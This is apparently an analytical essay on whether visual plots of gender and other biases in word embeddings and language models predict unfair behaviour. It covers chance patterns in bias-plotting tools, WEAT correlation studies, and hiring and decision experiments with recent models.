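A user who can try any words on any axis will sooner or later find a striking pattern, even if it is due to chance. WordBias shows how easily this can happen. Ghai and colleagues list words in the top quarter of each group's side of an axis. If half the vocabulary falls on each side, that quarter is an eighth of all words. With 50,000 words and scores assigned at random, the number that would qualify as both *poor* and *female* is

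$$\frac{50{,}000}{8^2} \approx 780$$

For three groups, such as *Black*, *Muslim* and *male*, it would be about 98. The paper prints 20 words for the first combination and 17 for the second, and calls them "some of the more striking associations". Many of the words share a theme, as *homelessness*, *eviction* and *layoffs* do for poor women. But someone choosing 20 words from several hundred could probably find a theme in random scores too. The five axes offer 40 combinations of two groups and 80 of three, so the user has 120 lists to search.

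Users are also free to choose the axis. Ghai and colleagues suggest that a user with several possible word lists for a group plot them all and keep the one that best fits their knowledge of the subject. This can weed out bad lists, but it also favours lists that confirm what the user already believes.

Filters can exaggerate a contrast too. For a plot of *google* against *microsoft*, Molino and colleagues removed words very close to the sum of the two vectors to find the most polarised words. A similar filter on a gender plot would hide many jobs close to both sets of pronouns and make the remaining jobs look more divided.

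Rathore and colleagues present "royalty bias" as a new type of bias that VERB can reveal. They place seven adjectives along an axis from *man* and *woman* to *king* and *queen*. *Majestic* lies toward the royal end and *obnoxious* toward the other. But *majestic* is close in meaning to *royal*, and seven hand-picked words can't show whether flattering adjectives in general lean that way.

None of these studies measured how often users mistake a chance pattern for bias. Researchers could measure this by showing people some plots with a real gender axis and others with an axis between random words, all labelled as gender. The false alarm rate would be the share of random plots in which people reported bias.

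### Checks to build into a tool

A tool could show random comparison words next to the chosen ones. Suppose *doctor* shifts toward the male axis between Wikipedia and Twitter by more than 98% of random words of similar frequency. That sounds convincing, but if the user noticed *doctor* because it moved most among 50 professions, the chance that at least one would move that far is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%$$

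if the professions shift independently and no more than random words do. The fair comparison is with the largest shift in each of many random sets of 50 words. WordBias already has a histogram of scores for the whole vocabulary, which at least shows whether a word's score is unusual.

Lists of a word's nearest neighbours in the full embedding space help users check whether words that look close in the plot really are close. VERB and Emblaze both provide these lists. When Emblaze compares two embeddings, it also draws a trail for each word that moves. The trail is wider and darker if more of the word's nearest neighbours have changed, so a word that moves across the plot but keeps its neighbours gets a faint trail.

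Error bars from resampled documents would let the user see at once whether *chef* changes sides from one sample to the next.

A tool could also hold back half the documents while the user explores. Once the user has chosen the axes and words, the tool would plot them in an embedding trained on the held-back half. A pattern that came from searching through many combinations would probably disappear, but a stereotype common in the whole collection should still be there.

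## Does a gendered plot predict unfair behaviour in use?

A stereotype in an embedding that survives all these checks can harm someone only if a system uses the vectors in a way that changes how it treats people. Direct tests of systems show that a word's position on a plot poorly predicts whether this happens. Some current models treat women more favourably than men but still give stereotyped answers.

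### From a vector to a ranking

The best-known account of how a vector could lead to harm is still a hypothetical search engine that ranks John's page above Mary's. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagined a search for a computer science PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University, whose directory has 127 nearly identical student pages. The search engine uses an embedding to recognise that *graduate research assistant* and *phd student* are related, which makes the results more relevant but has the side effect of ranking John higher. They did not test a real search engine.

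The example works because the pages differ only in the name, so even a tiny difference between the vectors decides the order. Suppose the name adds 0.01 to John's relevance score. If other differences between the pages produce score gaps with a standard deviation of 0.1, the extra 0.01 changes the order of only about 4% of pairs. The harm therefore depends on how close the candidates' scores are otherwise and on how the search engine uses the vectors.

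### Scores of embeddings against the behaviour of systems

By 2020, many researchers were debiasing embeddings on the assumption that this would make the systems built on them fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues found no earlier study that checked this assumption, so they tested it on two kinds of system in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020). One kind works out which person a pronoun refers to. In a sentence about a nurse treating a farmer who is screaming, a biased system may link *he* to the farmer but fail to link *she*. The other kind detects hate speech in tweets, and a biased one might miss more of the abuse aimed at one gender.

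The researchers trained word2vec and FastText embeddings and measured bias in each with the WEAT, using word sets such as career and family terms. They then made the embeddings more or less biased. In one method, they removed sentences that fitted or contradicted a stereotype, up to 5% of the training text. In the other, they moved selected words closer together or further apart after training. They avoided deleting the gender axis because that leaves most words' neighbours unchanged.

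For each altered embedding, they retrained the system and measured the gap in its performance between groups. They measured performance by precision, the share of the system's positive answers that are correct, and recall, the share of true cases that it finds. If WEAT scores predicted unfair behaviour, embeddings with higher scores would produce systems with wider gaps.

| System | Relationship between WEAT score and performance gap |
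|---|---|
| English pronouns, word2vec | Moderate positive correlation for precision and recall |
| English pronouns, FastText | No significant correlation |
| English hate speech | None overall |
| Spanish hate speech against women | No positive correlation, and a moderate negative one for precision with FastText |

The overall result for English hate speech hides opposite trends in recall. The WEAT score correlated positively with the gap in recall when the researchers moved words after training, and negatively when they changed the training text. An engineer who lowered the score by editing the text could therefore have widened the gap.

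Even with unaltered embeddings, the training method changed which group the hate speech detector served worse. Its precision was 10 points higher for abuse aimed at men than for abuse aimed at women with FastText, but 4 points lower with word2vec.

The pronoun system probably shows the clearest link because its test sentences are about occupations, and so are some of the WEAT words. A hate speech detector probably makes little use of the distance between *she* and *salary*. The study is limited because most of its data points come from deliberately distorted embeddings, and ordinary embeddings may differ in other ways.

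### Does matching the words help?

A later reply, *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024), tested whether the mismatch in vocabulary explained the earlier results. It took the words for its embedding scores from the tests of the systems themselves. The correlations were now moderate to high for pronouns, but there was still little or no correlation for hate speech. Even when the WEAT score was zero, the pronoun system's F-score differed by about 0.1 between the groups of sentences being compared. The paper therefore warns against using the WEAT instead of testing the system itself.

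*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that results for language models also depend on the choice of data. An earlier experiment had measured a model's internal bias score and its behaviour on the same dataset and found a strong correlation. When the researchers measured the internal score on a different dataset, the correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025).

So an embedding score can predict behaviour on a task when its words come from that task. But the analyst then needs to know the task in advance, and anyone who has the system and the task's test sentences can run the test directly. A general plot of occupations on a *she*–*he* axis isn't tied to a particular task in this way.

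### Associations and decisions in current models

Chatbots and other recent language models get further training after learning from raw text, which can change how they act on an association. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight recent models with Chilean surnames that suggest high or ordinary social status. In one task, each model divided 100 probability points among schools or universities of different prestige based on a surname alone. In another, it scored otherwise identical applicants for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid.

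Gemini 3.6 Flash rated elite surnames 62 points higher for high status than common ones, the largest gap of any model, yet the surname had almost no effect on its decisions. Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.20. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, so the correlation is weak evidence either way. The Gemini result is more informative because it shows that a strong association can have almost no effect on decisions. However, the study concerns status, not gender, and it measured associations by asking questions rather than plotting vectors.

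In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) measured projections onto an expertise axis inside language models. They built the axis by subtracting the average vector for sentences by novices from the average for sentences by experts. They then gave three models 111 CVs for an IT job, changing the names to suggest different genders and races. Adding the expertise direction raised Gemma-2-2B's hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 24.8%, so the direction does affect that model's decisions. Fuentes and Mueller report that projections onto the axis differed between demographic groups, but hiring rates did not differ significantly.

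They conclude that tests of behaviour can miss biases inside a model. Their evidence for gender is weak. In a related experiment with career questions, they describe gender differences in the projections, but report in a figure caption that these were not significant. Llama-3-8B also recommended hiring 95.3% of the candidates, which left little room for any group to do better than another.

In some tests, language models' decisions go against the usual stereotype. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested 29 models on candidates for 177 occupations. The models with further training selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men. Models trained only on raw text showed small effects, and in ten matched pairs the further training made the advantage for women about five times as large. The advantage grew with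 an occupation's wages. Someone looking at a plot that puts careers near male words would expect the opposite. However, the profiles stated each candidate's gender outright, so the effect may differ for real CVs, where a name is often the only clue.

The same model can give stereotyped answers to one question and favour women in another. *When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) tested six "decision models", which give probabilities for a fixed set of answers so that software can act on the most likely one. The tests included 70 yes/no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan or a visa. Five of the six models gave women a significantly higher probability of the favourable answer than men. One of those five, a model from Perplexity, was also asked which of two people fitted a stereotyped description, without any evidence. When it named someone, it chose the person the stereotype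 suggests 81% of the time.

Havinga's results also show that a small lean can have a large or small effect, depending on how close the options are. In the yes/no decisions, changing a man to a woman altered only 1% to 3.5% of the models' top answers, because most cases weren't close. But when a model from Cloudflare had to guess who had written a child's phrase that gave no clue to gender, its average probability for "girl" was 0.59, and 89% of its top answers that named a girl or a boy were "girl". Nothing else separated the options, so the lean decided most cases, as it does for John and Mary.

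### Women, men and age in GPT-2

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) includes both a plot of gendered words and a test of a chatbot. The plot, made using GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019, shows 3,495 social categories, such as *intern*, *secretary* and *chairman of the board*. The horizontal axis runs from female to male and the vertical axis from young to old. Categories that lean male also tend to lean old, with a correlation of 0.87.

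Because GPT-2's vectors are contextual, the researchers defined each end of an axis with 50 sentences. For gender, the sentences came in matching pairs, such as "he is a boy" and "she is a girl". For age, the sentences differed only in whether they referred to someone young or old. A category's gender score is the difference between its average closeness to the male sentences and to the female ones, and its age score works the same way. The researchers then rescaled both axes to run from 0 for the lowest category to 1 for the highest. This doesn't affect the correlation, but 0.5 no longer marks a category equally close to both ends.

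The axes may not be perpendicular, and if the vectors are evenly spread, an angle of about 30 degrees between the axes would by itself produce a correlation of 0.87. The article doesn't report the angle or show a version with perpendicular axes. The researchers tried other sentences and longer word lists, controlled for word frequency and multiple meanings, and found the pattern in eight other models. These checks make it unlikely that the pattern is an accident of one model or word list, but they don't rule out overlap between the axes as the cause of the correlation.

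An overlap would itself be an association between women and youth, but the 3,495 points would not be separate evidence for it. Plotting words such as *spoon* and *map* on the same axes would show whether the trend is specific to social categories.

The age axis may also measure rank. For models with one vector per word, the researchers defined the old end with *adult*, *senior* and *elder*. *Senior* often describes a position in an organisation. If texts describe more men than women in senior positions, that could strengthen the trend even without any association between women and youth.

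### What the census and the images add

According to the US census, women and men at work don't differ systematically in age. In 2023, the correlation between the share of women in an occupation and its median age was −0.05 across 594 occupations, and it wasn't significant in any year from 2011 onward. So the pattern in GPT-2 doesn't simply reflect who does which job. The census and the plot match only loosely, however, because the plot also includes categories that aren't occupations, such as *neighbour*.

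The study also found that women looked or were younger than men across more than 1.3 million images and thousands of videos. Among celebrities on the film site IMDb, whose real ages are public, women were 6.5 years younger on average when photographed. This evidence doesn't depend on the axes, so it makes the general claim that online media associate women with youth much more convincing than the plot alone would.

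Guilbeault and colleagues also tested whether using a real search engine affects what people believe. They had 459 Americans search Google Images, some for occupations and others for unrelated things such as apples, and estimate the average age of people in various jobs. Those who chose a picture of a woman for an occupation gave an estimate 5.46 years lower than those who chose a man. Participants picked the pictures themselves, so their existing beliefs could account for some of this gap, although Science Media Centre Spain's *Online images and texts portray women as less experienced than men* (2025) quotes an expert who describes it as the causal effect of the search. People who searched for unrelated things already gave estimates 2.15 years lower for jobs they thought of as female. Searching for the occupations widened that difference by about 0.84 years, which is a better estimate of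 what the images added.

### The CVs written by a chatbot

In June 2024, Guilbeault and colleagues had the chatbot GPT-4o mini write CVs for 54 occupations. They used 16 female and 16 male names, matched for popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest, and requested 20 CVs for each combination of name and occupation, or 34,560 in all. On average, the women in these CVs were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience.

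The researchers then had the same model score these CVs, along with about 5,000 that it had written without a given name, from 1 to 100. Older applicants got higher scores, and each additional year of age raised men's scores by 0.04 points more than women's. Over 30 years that comes to 1.2 points, which could matter when an employer ranks many similar applicants. Older men scored highest, but young women scored higher than young men.

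The scores can't show how much of this comes from gender and age themselves, because the model also wrote the CVs. An older man's CV may describe more experience or better skills. Scoring identical CVs with only the name and date of birth changed would separate these explanations.

The results for GPT-2 and GPT-4o mini agree, but they come from different models, so the study doesn't test whether a plot predicts behaviour. That test would need a single open model. Researchers could plot the 54 occupations in that model, have it write the CVs, and check whether the age gap between women and men is wider in the occupations where the plot predicts a wider gap.

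Newer models may also treat age differently. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) compared ten models before and after further training and found that it made them 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants, whereas GPT-4o mini had given older applicants higher scores. The tasks differ, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that a 2024 result holds for another model.

### What a plot adds to a direct test

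The most direct test of a system is to change only a person's gender in a realistic input and see whether the output changes. A plot can't replace this test, but it can suggest cases testers might not think of, because an embedding can rank thousands of words in seconds. For example, if a plot links women with youth, testers have a reason to vary age as well as gender. GPT-4o mini's scores favoured young women and older men, so a test of gender alone would have averaged the two advantages together.

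Plots of a model's internal vectors can also point to associations that might affect its answers later. Fuentes and Mueller suggest that unusual prompts or further training could bring hidden biases into a model's answers, but they did not test this. An association that has no effect today is therefore a reason to repeat the direct test after each update, but it is not evidence of harm.

When researchers study a body of text, such as novels from the 1910s, they have no system to test. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise against using the WEAT to judge models, but they still consider it a good tool for describing human texts.

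Testing for unfair behaviour is harder when a company releases a model before anyone knows how customers will use it. Havinga found no measurements of bias in the published descriptions of the decision models. The company could test common uses, such as screening loan applications, and use plots to look for others that need testing. Each customer would still have to test its own system, because a neutral plot doesn't show that a particular use is fair.

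A job applicant rejected by a private hiring system usually can't test the system directly or plot its vectors. Plotting a public embedding would show the applicant that gendered associations are common in text, but not whether they contributed to the rejection.
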